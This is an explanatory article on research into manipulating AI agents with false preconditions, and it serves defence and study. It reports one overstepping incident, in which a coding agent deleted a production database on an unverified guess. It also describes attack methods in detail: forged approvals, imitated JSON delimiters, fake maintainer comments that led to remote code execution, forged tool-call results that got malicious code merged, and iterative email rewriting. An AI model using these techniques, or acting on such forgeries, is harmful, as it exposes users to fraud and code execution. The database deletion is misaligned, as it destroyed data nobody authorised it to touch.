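# How AI agents are manipulated through false beliefs about preconditions

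## What a precondition is, and how a false one misleads an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client, a browser or a command shell. People use agents to answer mail, pay invoices and change code, and much of the text an agent reads while doing these jobs comes from strangers. In the best-known attack, an attacker plants a command in this text and succeeds if the agent obeys it. An attacker can also succeed without a command, by making the agent believe that a condition for some action has been met. For instance, if the user has asked the agent to pay whatever a manager approves, the agent will make a payment that it falsely believes the manager has approved.

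A *precondition* is something that must hold for an action to be right. A *false-precondition attack* makes the agent believe that a precondition holds when it does not, so the action seems permitted or even required.

### The agent loop

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a system prompt, in which the developer lists the tools and sets guidelines. The model returns a decision, either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model judges the task complete.

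The *agent context* is everything the model reads when it chooses its next step: instructions, tool results, history and memory. Choi and colleagues divide it into instructions, which come from the developer and the user, and agent data, which the agent retrieves or generates during the run. Nobody intends the data to control the agent, but it has to affect what the agent does, because an agent that ignored it could not read the amount on an invoice.

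*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that reaches the agent through content it retrieves. The attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request, but can send an email, or write a web page or a comment on a code repository, that one of the agent's tools will later fetch. (In a direct injection, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines it, the adversarial text sits in the input that goes straight to the model, such as a user message.) The most studied kind is *instruction injection*, in which the agent obeys a command planted in that content. Choi and colleagues write it as a formula. With $I$ for the instructions, $D$ for the agent data and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, and leaving out a division within $D$ that matters for forged records, the attack succeeds when

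$$\text{LLM}(I,\; D \,\Vert\, D_A) \;\approx\; \text{LLM}(I \,\Vert\, D_A,\; D)$$

where $\Vert$ means that the second text sits inside the first. The model produces nearly the output it would have produced if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions.

A false-precondition attack does not change $I$. Its distinguishing feature is that the model produces nearly the same output as it would if the attacker's claim were true.

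### The refund example

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. They argue that what matters is whether the department head really gave the approval, not that the email contains an instruction.

In a version of the example with a user, the user tells an agent to pay the refund requests that the department head has approved. One of the dozen requests in the inbox comes from an attacker, who describes a trip, gives a sum and an account number, and falsely states that the department head has approved the request.

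1. *Observation.* The agent calls its email tool, and the tool returns the messages. The attacker's sentence is now in the agent context. All that the agent has learned so far is that an email from a certain address contains a statement about an approval.
2. *Claim.* The model works through the messages and extracts what the task needs, which is a list of requests with a sum and an approval status for each. Next to the attacker's request it puts "approved". The words "according to the person who wants the money" have dropped out.
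3. *Belief.* When the model chooses its next step, it treats the approval as settled. "Belief" means no more than this here: a statement on whose truth the next step depends.
4. *Tool call.* The user wants approved requests paid, and this request counts as approved, so the agent calls the payment tool with the attacker's sum and account number. The payment tool checks that the account number has the right format. It has no way to check what the department head decided.

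The agent never disobeyed its user. The user supplied the command, and the attacker supplied only the condition.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observed the second step in the reasoning text of Claude Sonnet 4.6, running as an email assistant. When a plain email claimed an authorisation, the model flagged it as a prompt injection. They then had an attacker model rewrite the email over several rounds, until it contained a forged earlier reply from the user inside a quoted thread. This time the model wrote in its reasoning that the user had "explicitly stated" the authorisation, when only an email claimed that she had. This is a single trace, and a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its output, but the attribution disappears at the same point as in the example.

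Whether the attack works depends on what the user asks. If the user had wanted only a summary of the inbox, the false sentence would have produced only a wrong line in the summary. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) builds this limitation into its threat model. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can foresee what kinds of decision will draw on his messages but does not know the user's exact task, so he cannot ensure that any given run reaches the decision he wants to corrupt. A planted command supplies its own task, but to succeed it needs the agent to put that task ahead of what the user asked for.

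### Three definitions

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) provides definitions for this kind of case. The paper is about multimodal agents, which read screenshots and scanned documents as well as text, but its definitions don't depend on the agent being multimodal.

A predicate is a checkable statement that is true or false in a given case. Take an action $a$, an observation $o$ and a trusted user instruction $u$. A predicate $p$ is **action-critical** for $a$ if flipping $p$, with $u$ and the tool policy held fixed, changes the correct decision about $a$. The possible decisions are allow, ask and block. "The department head approved this request" is action-critical for the payment because flipping it from true to false changes the correct decision from allow to block. "The employee travelled by train" is not, unless the refund policy treats trains differently. The paper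 contrasts an invented object in an image caption, which may not matter, with an invented recipient in a payment, which does.

The definition refers to the *correct* decision, regardless of what the agent considered. So a predicate can be action-critical even when neither the model nor its surrounding program represents it. Usually neither does, because most software that runs agents leaves preconditions implicit.

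Let $\Phi_a$ be the set of preconditions of an action $a$. The action has an **unsupported precondition** if the agent treats some $p \in \Phi_a$ as true although $p$ is false, absent, or derived only from untrusted content. In the refund example, $p$ is false if the department head rejected the request. It is absent if nothing in the agent's context indicates whether the request was approved and the agent assumes it was, perhaps because every other request in the batch had been approved. It is derived only from untrusted content if the only evidence of approval is the requester's own email.

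This last clause covers true claims as well as false ones, which can seem harsh. Suppose an honest employee, Ana, sends an email with exactly the attacker's sentence, and her department head did approve the payment. For both requests, the agent's only evidence is one sentence written by someone who wants to be paid. If Ana's precondition counted as supported, support would depend on a fact the agent cannot see, and any rule that let her payment through on this evidence would let the attacker's through too. "Supported" describes the agent's evidence, so Ana's claim becomes supported once the agent finds the approval somewhere requesters cannot write to, such as the finance system's record.

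One check in the paper examines whether a claim's wording shows what supports it. The paper labels 150 claims from its audit of recorded runs as trusted, untrusted or unsupported, according to where their evidence came from. Claude Opus 4.7 then assigned the same labels using only the text of each claim and some context about the benchmark. The two sets of labels agreed in 33.3% of cases, which is what random choice among three labels would give. Claude tended to accept a claim that contained a phrase like "trusted instruction", whatever its actual source. Because Claude was deliberately not shown the sources, the figure mostly measures how much the text leaves out.

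**Hallucination-to-action conversion** occurs when an unsupported claim that the model has generated or adopted satisfies, substitutes for or masks a required precondition, and so changes the action that the agent executes. The agent treats the precondition as *satisfied* because the attacker's email states that the approval the user required has been given. If the email instead stated that the finance office had cleared all travel claims, the agent would *substitute* that clearance for the approval. If it stated that small sums need no approval, it would *mask* the precondition, and the agent would never look for an approval.

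The definition stretches the word "hallucination". A model that accurately reports the false claims in an email, and believes them, has adopted someone else's falsehood, which isn't hallucination in the usual sense. The definition also covers an agent that pays Ana based on her email alone, even when nobody loses money, because it identifies a defect in how the agent came to act.

This is measured as the percentage of unsupported action-critical claims that reach unsafe execution across a set of runs. An audit of 500 tasks planned by GPT-5.4 found 1,103 such claims. With no defence, all 1,103 reached execution. When the only defence was safety instructions in the prompt, 547 did, or 49.6%. The first result tells us little, because the undefended system in this replay of recorded plans had nothing that could stop an action, and it executed every task in the wider test set, safe or unsafe.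 The second is more informative, because the safety instructions had a chance to stop the claims.

### The instruction path and the false-precondition path

Zhang, Zheng and Yang assume an adversary who controls part of what the agent observes, but not the user's instruction, the system policy or the tools. Such an adversary can cause an unsafe action in two ways. On the *instruction path*, the agent follows a command in untrusted content. On the *false-precondition path*, untrusted or ambiguous content leads the agent to believe that a precondition is true; their example is the belief that a page shows an official domain. In the refund example, an email containing a command to transfer money would use the instruction path.

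Other papers draw similar distinctions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates "attribution confusion", where the agent mistakes planted instructions for the user's, from "judgment manipulation", where content steers the agent's reasoning without explicit instructions. Judgment manipulation covers more than false preconditions, since it also includes self-promotional rhetoric in a paper the agent is reviewing, which need not assert anything false. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, has a category closer to the refund case, called "approval and authority spoofing", in which the agent treats a forged approval as a legitimate reason to act.

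Zhang, Zheng and Yang split their 4,805 unsafe test tasks into 3,805 that involve an injected instruction and 1,000 that do not. With only the safety prompt as a defence, the *unsafe action rate* (the share of unsafe test tasks in which the unsafe action goes ahead) was 50.96% for tasks with an injected instruction and 85.70% for those without. They say the gap arises because filtering instructions does nothing about false preconditions.

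That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups differ in much more than the path. The 3,805 injection tasks come from three existing benchmarks, AgentDojo, AgentDyn and VPI-Bench. The other 1,000 tasks come from a fourth, SafeToolBench, which contains no injections and whose attack success rate is set to zero by definition. Results also vary widely across the three injection benchmarks, from 16.99% on VPI-Bench to 61.27% on AgentDyn. Differences between benchmarks could therefore explain some unknown part of the gap.

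Zhang, Bertran and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. In each of 90 cases they held the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome fixed and changed only the planted text. In one case a buyer disputes a damaged item, the platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, and the attacker wants $1,074.99. The planted text can target the agent's objective, typically by ordering the larger refund, or its picture of the current state, by asserting that the larger sum is the authorised one. Averaged over five models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5) with no defence in place, the first kind succeeded in 15.0% of runs and the second in 18.6%. Some other false claims did worse than orders. Claims about what would happen after an action succeeded in 13.7% of runs, and claims about what a displayed value means succeeded in 12.4%. Against these undefended models,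 a false statement of fact worked about as well as a command, though it failed in most runs.

### The same action without an attacker

Suppose that the department head's approvals arrive as a scanned list. She approved request 17, but the model reads the number as 11. Nobody has lied, but the agent pays request 11 with the same tool call that the attacker would have induced. The model *generated* the unsupported claim instead of adopting it, but what follows the claim is the same in both cases. Zhang, Zheng and Yang conclude that a filter on prompts cannot reliably tell an attack from a model's own false belief, and their design requires outside evidence for each precondition, whatever caused the error.

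In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of a software company called PocketOS, reported that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database. While working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing), the agent hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, which took a single call. The volume held production data. Crane questioned the agent afterwards and quoted its reply, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. On that account, the precondition was absent in the sense defined above, because the agent acted on a belief that nothing supported.

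Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the model's diagnosis of its own failure, which is not a dependable record of what produced the call. There were also other faults besides the false belief. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an access token with far broader permissions than its intended function required, and backups stored on the same volume as the data. Even if the agent's guess had been right, it would have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

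Honest but mistaken people can also give an agent a false belief. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that complete a task correctly and are then falsely told they got it wrong. The precondition for a repair is that something is broken. An agent that accepts the false feedback assumes this precondition is met and damages work that was fine.

### Where the distinction blurs

The refund email is a mixed case, since it asks for money and also makes a false claim about an approval. Here the request is harmless by itself, because handling requests is the agent's job. In other messages it is harder to tell whether the request or the false claim led the agent to act.

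Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built pairs of emails that help isolate the effect of a false authorisation. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause asserts an authorisation the user never gave, such as a company policy that lets the assistant send acknowledgements. In the other, the clause is neutral, though it may still mention that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama 3.3 70B sent an email anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false authorisation and 49.8% without it, a difference of about four percentage points. Most of the unsafe behaviour would have happened without the false claim, but someone who tested only the first version might have attributed all of it to that claim.

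*Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a result of this mixed kind. It gave Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open-weight model from 2024, tools for actions such as sending a payment or submitting a web form. It then presented deceptive claims that contained instructions, each with a user request that, if fulfilled, would carry out what the claim solicited. The model made the harmful call in 77 of 100 trials. Because the command and the false claim both favored the same action, the result doesn't show which one caused the harmful calls. *The Claws in Plain Sight* notes that an injected instruction can also change how a model interprets the results of earlier tool calls, in which case the agent acquires a false belief by obeying a command.

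Researchers also disagree about what to call this kind of manipulation. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of how attackers word their injections, treats every injection as giving an instruction. It classifies a false premise or a claim of authority as a *reason to comply* with that instruction, one of six features of the text that an attacker can vary. Its data show that attackers combine techniques. Among 4,663 templates from public benchmarks, the median template used three, and only 38.3% stayed within one of the taxonomy's six classes. But Damianakis and Psounis built their corpus from prompt-injection datasets and counted each attack instruction as one record, so the corpus could hardly have included an attack without an instruction.

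Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian come close to the reverse view. They hold that an injection supplies a false value for some feature of the context, and that the action would be appropriate if that value were true. On this account, even the crude order to ignore all previous prompts amounts to a false claim of authorisation, so the instruction path is a special case of the false-precondition path.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues define injection by the source's authority, not by wording. Planted content is an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether by an order or a statement. A false claim about something the source does have authority to determine is plain misinformation. In the refund example, the person requesting the refund is the proper source for why she took the trip, and if she lies about that, she deceives the agent as she would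 a human clerk, but she is not the proper source for whether the department head approved. A false-precondition attack that arrives by email therefore counts as indirect prompt injection on their definition, though not as instruction injection.

The line is not always easy to apply. Two annotators checked 111 candidate cases against the three conditions for an injection. They agreed least often, in 84.7% of cases, on the authority condition, which requires the user's request to fix the decision or name the record that resolves it. An instruction to "pay the approved refunds", for example, does not name the record in which an approval has to appear. The researchers made their benchmark cases meet this condition by writing the decision or the name of the record into the user's request.

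## Forged records that the agent takes for trusted data

Suppose the user tells the refund agent to pay only requests that the finance system lists as approved. The agent should then give no weight to a requester's own statement, because requesters cannot write to the finance system. But an attacker without write access can still send an email containing text that looks to the model like a result from that system. Choi and colleagues call this *agent data injection*. The attacker's text enters the agent's context as untrusted data, and the model misreads it as trusted.

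### Trusted and untrusted data

By their definition, trusted data is data that a tool or the agent's own program generates by its internal logic. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control, directly or indirectly, including data that a tool fetches from outside and passes on more or less unchanged.

A single record can contain both trusted and untrusted data. An email tool often returns messages in JSON, a text format that encloses each record in braces and lists its fields by name and value. The field names are trusted because they come from the tool, and the sender's address and message identifier are trusted because the email service fills them in. The subject and body are untrusted because they come from whoever wrote the email. If a user wants the agent to act only on emails from her manager, the agent has to rely on the sender field and ignore any sender named in the body.

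Whether data is trusted depends on who can write it. The manager's address in the sender field is trusted data even if the manager is wrong about the invoice.

With the agent data split into a trusted part $D_T$ and an untrusted part $D_U$, the formula for instruction injection becomes

$$\text{LLM}(I,\; (D_T,\; D_U \,\Vert\, D_A)) \;\approx\; \text{LLM}(I \,\Vert\, D_A,\; (D_T,\; D_U))$$

and the formula for agent data injection is

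$$\text{LLM}(I,\; (D_T,\; D_U \,\Vert\, D_A)) \;\approx\; \text{LLM}(I,\; (D_T \,\Vert\, D_A,\; D_U))$$

In both attacks, the attacker has only placed text in an email body, a comment or some other field he controls, so the left-hand sides are identical. The right-hand sides differ because the model mistakes that text for different things. Under instruction injection, the model treats the text as part of its instructions, so the agent drops the user's task for the attacker's. The model's output under agent data injection is nearly the same as if a tool had produced the text, so the agent continues the user's task using the attacker's facts.

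Neither formula fits the plain lie in the refund email, because the model can correctly read the sentence about the approval as part of an email body and still believe it. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction about résumés that contain concealed, invented experience. Such a résumé can bias a model that screens applicants, but the model does not misread it as trusted data. An agent that disbelieves what strangers write will resist the plain lie but not a forged record, because it does not recognise that a stranger wrote the record.

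*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, used "data injection" more broadly to mean any malicious data that influences an agent without explicitly telling it to do something. That definition includes cases without a forged record, such as when an agent looks up an installation guide on the web and, trying to be helpful, treats the page as steps to carry out.

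### How one email becomes two

A program that formats data for a model uses *delimiters* to mark where each piece begins and ends, such as the quotation marks around a value, the braces around a record or the tags around a tool's result. When an agent reads email, the model depends on these characters to tell the sender field from the body, and the attack exploits that dependence.

1. The attacker sends one email from his own address. Partway through the body he imitates the characters that would close one email record and open another. In the imitation record he gives the sender as Alice, a colleague of the user.
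2. The email tool copies the whole body into the body field, since to the tool these characters are plain text. Wherever the body contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a backslash in front of it. This step, known as escaping, signals to any program that reads the result that the mark belongs to the text. An ordinary JSON parser would find one email, from the attacker.
3. The model receives the result as a run of text, with no parser in between. It takes the imitated characters for real boundaries and finds two emails, the second of them from Alice.
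4. The user has asked for something that depends on who sent what, and the agent does it on the basis of the second email.

Choi and colleagues call this technique *probabilistic delimiter injection* and contrast it with SQL injection, a classic attack on databases. SQL injection exploits websites that place a visitor's input between quotation marks in a database command. If the input contains the right kind of quotation mark, the database's parser ends the value there and reads the rest as part of the command. The parser follows exact rules, so the wrong kind of mark has no effect, and it always reads a quotation mark escaped with a backslash as text. A language model doesn't apply exact rules, so it may accept a delimiter that every parser would reject, or ignore the backslash and treat an escaped delimiter as a real one.

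A forged JSON record can fool GPT-5.2 without reproducing JSON's delimiters exactly. In tests, the model returned the attacker's data in 41.8% of attacks when the record's quotation marks were escaped. The rate was 43.3% with curly quotation marks, which JSON does not recognise as delimiters, and 38.8% with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. No test used an exact, unescaped copy of the delimiters, so the results do not establish whether escaping lowers the success rate, but many attacks succeeded despite it. Removing the suspicious characters altogether would also damage links and file paths that the agent has to read.

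Exact imitation mattered more on web page data. The tools that turn web pages into text for real web agents do not escape delimiters, so an attacker can copy the genuine ones. The attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with genuine delimiters and in 20.0% to 53.3% of cases with substitutes. Across all six models tested, structurally complete fake JSON records also succeeded more often (31.3% to 43.3% of attacks) than loose fake fields that formed no valid record (11.8% to 20.0%).

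### Why models misread structure

Models misread JSON even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), whose benchmark inspired the design of the six-model test, examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by hand. One common error was taking a value from the right field of the wrong record. For example, a model gave the floor area of one type of hotel room when asked for that of another.

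Research on a related problem suggests why attackers can exploit these errors. The program around a model labels each stretch of the agent's context with a role, such as user or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge where text comes from by how it sounds rather than by its label. Models mistook fabricated reasoning in user prompts and tool results for their own, and attacks that planted it succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models. The degree of confusion, measured inside the model before it produced any output, predicted whether an attack would work.

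Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, distinguished two cues that a model might use to identify who sent a message. One is content, since short requests tend to come from users and blocks of JSON tend to come from tools. The other is structure, meaning the markers around a message. Modern systems separate messages with special tokens that outside text cannot produce, because a typed imitation reaches the model as ordinary characters. A model could therefore always identify the sender from the last genuine marker. To test whether models do this, the researchers showed them conversations with misleading content or imitation markers and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to misleading content.

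Their explanation is that in ordinary training conversations the content, the look of the markers and the genuine markers all agree, so a model can do perfectly well in training without learning to rely on the genuine markers. When they trained Qwen3.5-27B further to resist misleading content, it still failed against imitations of its own message markers, and training it against imitation markers did not make it more resistant to misleading content.

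These experiments mostly concern forged user messages, which contain commands. *ChatInject* (2025) used the same technique to make an agent obey a planted command that it ignored in plain text. A forged record contains a factual claim instead, so success rates from one attack do not transfer to the other. Both attacks still rely on the model inferring a text's source from its appearance, and Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy classifies both forged user messages and "counterfeit tool results" as "structural spoofing". The model probably has less evidence of the source for data fields than for messages. The quotation marks and braces around a field are ordinary characters, so no unforgeable marker separates a sender field from a body field. At best, a backslash distinguishes a quotation mark that the attacker typed from one that the tool added.

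### Attacks on shipping products

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the technique on products already in use. Their attack on web agents makes the agent click the wrong button. A web agent's page-reading tool gives the model a list of the page's elements, each with a short description and an identifier. The agent's program keeps a separate table that links each identifier to the real element on the page. To click an element, the model names its identifier, and the program looks it up in the table.

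On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review containing text that looked like another entry in the list of page elements. This fake entry described a "Read More" button but gave it the purchase button's identifier. The user asked only for a summary of the reviews. To load the rest of the text, the model named that identifier, and the program clicked the purchase button. The false precondition was that the identifier belonged to a button that only showed more of a review. The program's table remained correct throughout and still matched the identifier to the purchase button.

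The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three number the elements of a page in order, so an attacker can work out the purchase button's number in advance. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives each element a random identifier. Choi writes in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on his laboratory's website, that the attack on Claude in Chrome still works with later models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but he gives no success rate.

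A second demonstration used coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. A developer who hits a known error asks the agent to apply the fix that the project's maintainer suggested in the discussion. Specifying the maintainer is sensible because anyone can comment. The tool returns each comment with its author's name and role, and the agents generally refused commands from unknown users when the researchers tried the task without a forgery.

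The researchers then posted a comment containing text that imitated the start of another comment, apparently by a maintainer, that recommended installing a certain package. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI accepted the false precondition that a maintainer had recommended the package, and ran the command. They did check who was speaking, as the user wanted, but the name they checked was one the attacker had typed. The result is remote code execution, in which a stranger who can post a comment can run his own program on the developer's computer. The forgery worked whether the agent fetched the discussion as JSON or as plain text, where little more than line breaks and bold type separates one comment from the next.

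The same three coding agents also accepted a forged record of a check that never ran. On GitHub, an outside contributor proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which contains a written description and the changed code. An agent reads the two with separate tool calls. In this attack, the user asks the agent to look at a pull request and merge it if it looks good. The attacker has written into the description a fake call to fetch the code, followed by a fake result. In the demonstration on Claude Code, the fake result showed a small improvement to a login page, while the real change added a malicious script to that page. The model wrongly concluded that it had already fetched the code and found it harmless. Because it believed this precondition for merging was met, it proceeded to merge without making the real call.

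An attacker can do more with a forged tool call than with a forged name or identifier, because he can make up any call and any result. To deceive the agent that consults the finance system, he would include a fake lookup of his own request in his email, with "approved" as the result.

Claude in Chrome and the three coding agents ask the user to confirm such actions by default, so the harm also depended on the user's approval. However, the confirmation messages gave little sign that anything was wrong. In two further demonstrations, the agents only misreported who had written a message. ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email, named a third party as the sender of the attacker's message. Claude Code, connected to the workplace chat service Slack, attributed an ordinary member's words to the channel's administrator.

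The researchers notified the vendors of all the affected products before submitting the paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied. Choi later told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, and that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." The site knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

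### Success rates

Choi and colleagues measured how often six models misread forged records. In each of 157 test cases, a model received one tool result and a question about it, with no defence beyond its own training. The tool result was in JSON in 112 cases and in a format that lists web page elements in the other 45. Most of the JSON came from real GitHub and Google Workspace data, such as comments, emails and calendar entries, while the researchers wrote the web pages. Some questions asked for one value, such as who wrote the first comment. Others required the model to go through the whole result, for example to count the events in a calendar. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

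| Model | Correct answers without an attack, JSON | Attack success rate, JSON | Attack success rate, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The samples seem to be small. Every attack success rate for web pages is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attacks per model, and the JSON rates fit 67 attacks per model. If these counts are right, the best and worst models on JSON differ by eight successful attacks, which is too few to rank them confidently. The differences on web pages are harder to attribute to chance, because five of the 15 attacks would have succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, five against Gemini 3 Pro, and all 15 against both OpenAI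 models.

These tests measure whether a model believes a forged record. The researchers also tested working agents by adding 108 forged-record attacks to AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, chat, banking and travel tasks. Of these attacks, 49.1% succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence. The scoring counted both false answers and harmful tool calls as successes, so some of the successes may have been only false answers. Payments made up little of the test, with 9 attacks in the banking suite compared with 55 in the office suite.

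The same agent obeyed only 0.2% of the 935 instruction injections that come with AgentDojo. Whatever training had taught GPT-5.2 to ignore those commands did not protect it against forged records, and most of the existing defences that the researchers added did not eliminate the difference. The 0.2% figure probably overstates how well models resist commands in general, because AgentDojo dates from 2024 and developers have had time to train their models against attacks like those in it. When Edelman and colleagues delivered the malicious tasks from AgentDojo's office suite as forged user messages, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of them, nearly as many as when the user really asked (49.8%). Their set-up favoured the attacker because it left the injected characters unescaped, but it shows that a command in a convincing forged wrapper can succeed far more often than AgentDojo's stock commands. The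 difference between 49.1% and 0.2% may therefore be due as much to the forged structure as to the switch from commands to facts.

### What the attacker has to know

A forger needs to know what a genuine record looks like. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format, and they describe how they recovered it for each product. Recovering it is fairly easy when the agent's own software builds the format. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI display the GitHub comments they fetch, so anyone who runs these agents can see the format. Nanobrowser's source code is public. The researchers had to reverse-engineer Claude in Chrome and Antigravity.

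The forged code review was harder to prepare because the markers around tool calls come from the company's servers, where an attacker cannot see them. The researchers obtained them by jailbreaking the models, in this case by steering a conversation until the model output the markers it should have withheld. They concede that this may not always work. Choi told The Hacker News that it had worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though some took more effort than others. A company's smaller models tend to use the same format as its larger ones and are easier to jailbreak, so an attacker can start with those.

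As with the plain lie in the refund email, success also depends on what the user asks for. A false maintainer's comment achieves little unless a developer sends an agent to that discussion for a fix, and a forged code review works only if the user lets the agent decide whether to merge. The product review requires less, only that a shopper ask for a summary and the agent decide to click for more.

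## False claims of permission and false requirements

Lying in ordinary prose, unlike forging a record, requires no knowledge of formats, and one well-chosen sentence can be enough. Two kinds of lie lead agents to take actions their users never asked for. A *false permission* removes an objection to the action by claiming that someone with the authority to approve it has done so, as when a requester says that the department head approved his refund. A *false requirement* gives the agent a reason to act through a claim that the user's task cannot continue until the agent takes some step, such as a notice that the finance system will release no refunds until the agent has sent it the staff list.

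### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse false permissions using *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, whether information may be shared depends on the norms of the context, not just on its content. For example, a patient may tell her doctor about an illness, but the doctor is not allowed to pass the same information to the patient's employer.

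Each norm has five parameters, which earlier researchers used to decide what an agent may disclose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use them to decide what actions an agent may take. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. For the refund payment, the parameters are:

- The *sender* is whoever originated the request, here the person who wants the money.
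- The *receiver* is whoever gets the result of the action, here the holder of the account.
- The *subject* is whoever has data or interests at stake, here the employer whose money it is.
- The *information type* is, in this extended use, the action itself: a payment of a certain sum.
- The *transmission principle* is the condition that makes the action legitimate. For an agent this is its *delegation*, meaning what the user has authorised it to do. The user here has authorised payment if the department head approved the request.

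The attacker's sentence about the department head misstates only the transmission principle, which is the condition under which information may be shared. It leaves the requester, the account, the employer and the sum unchanged. The forged maintainer's comment on GitHub misstated the sender.

An agent that gets all five parameters right can still misjudge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user and whether it harms anyone else. An attacker who cannot falsify a parameter can try to sway this judgement with arguments. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the two approaches separately.

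The theory helps sort attacks and shows which fact an agent would have to establish before acting, but it doesn't give the agent a way to establish that fact.

### Emails rewritten until the agent acts

The experiment on parameters used an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every scenario the user had asked it only to read messages, for example to summarise them, so any email it sent was unauthorised. The attacker, another copy of the same model, read the assistant's system prompt and wrote an email meant to make sending a reply look appropriate. The attacker was not allowed to give the assistant orders. A third model, the judge, then reported whether the assistant had treated the claimed permission as the user's own words or as something the sender alleged, and the attacker used this report to write the next version of the email.

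Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sampled 150 scenarios and attacked each in three independent streams of up to 15 attempts. They counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if the assistant sent an email in any stream. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The original emails, which came from the paired set with and without a false authorisation, succeeded in one of the 150 (0.67%).

Some of that difference comes from persistence, since the attacker had up to 45 attempts at each scenario. But its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so what it wrote mattered more than how often it tried. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it beneath the new email. The researchers had told the attacker that the assistant would trust the user's quoted words more than a sender's account of them, and had instructed it to strongly prefer forged quotations. The 61.4% is therefore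 the first-email success rate of a well-briefed attacker that also knows the assistant's system prompt.

The assistant's instructions also helped the attacker, because they required it to send an email directly whenever sending was appropriate, without asking the user first. Being able to ask would have given it a safer way to handle its doubts. The stakes were also low. Many of the emails it sent were routine acknowledgements, and the experiment does not establish that it would have released money as readily.

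To test whether the weakness was specific to one model, the researchers took the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models. The emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker can therefore prepare an email using a model he has access to and send it to someone whose assistant runs on another. By contrast, attacks that rely on optimised strings of nonsense characters often fail when moved between models.

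### How the sender's claim became the user's own

One published run shows the effect of the rewriting. A user named Michelle asks her assistant to summarise messages from human resources about training. One message requests an acknowledgement that her team attended a course, and its sender mentions that a colleague in compliance has cleared the assistant to send such acknowledgements. The assistant summarises the message, points out that Michelle herself has not given it this authorisation, and does not send the acknowledgement.

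The attacker then stops using the colleague and forges an earlier reply from Michelle, in which she mentions that her assistant handles routine acknowledgements. This time the assistant reminds Michelle of what she wrote in her "earlier reply" and offers to send the acknowledgement. It no longer treats the permission as an outsider's claim, but it still leaves the decision to her.

In the next version, the forged reply covers routine personnel matters in general. The assistant again believes Michelle wrote it, but objects that an acknowledgement for a compliance record is a formal matter and recommends that she answer personally. The attacker then changes the forged reply to mention training confirmations specifically and adds that other department heads have already answered, and the assistant sends the email.

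For the attack to work, the assistant had to attribute the permission to the user, which took one rewrite, and the permission had to cover the action, which took two more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian saw the same narrowing in other runs. When the assistant held back because it lacked some detail, the attacker added that detail to the forged quotation. In another variation, the attacker dated the forged message later than a restriction the user had imposed, so that the message seemed to replace the restriction.

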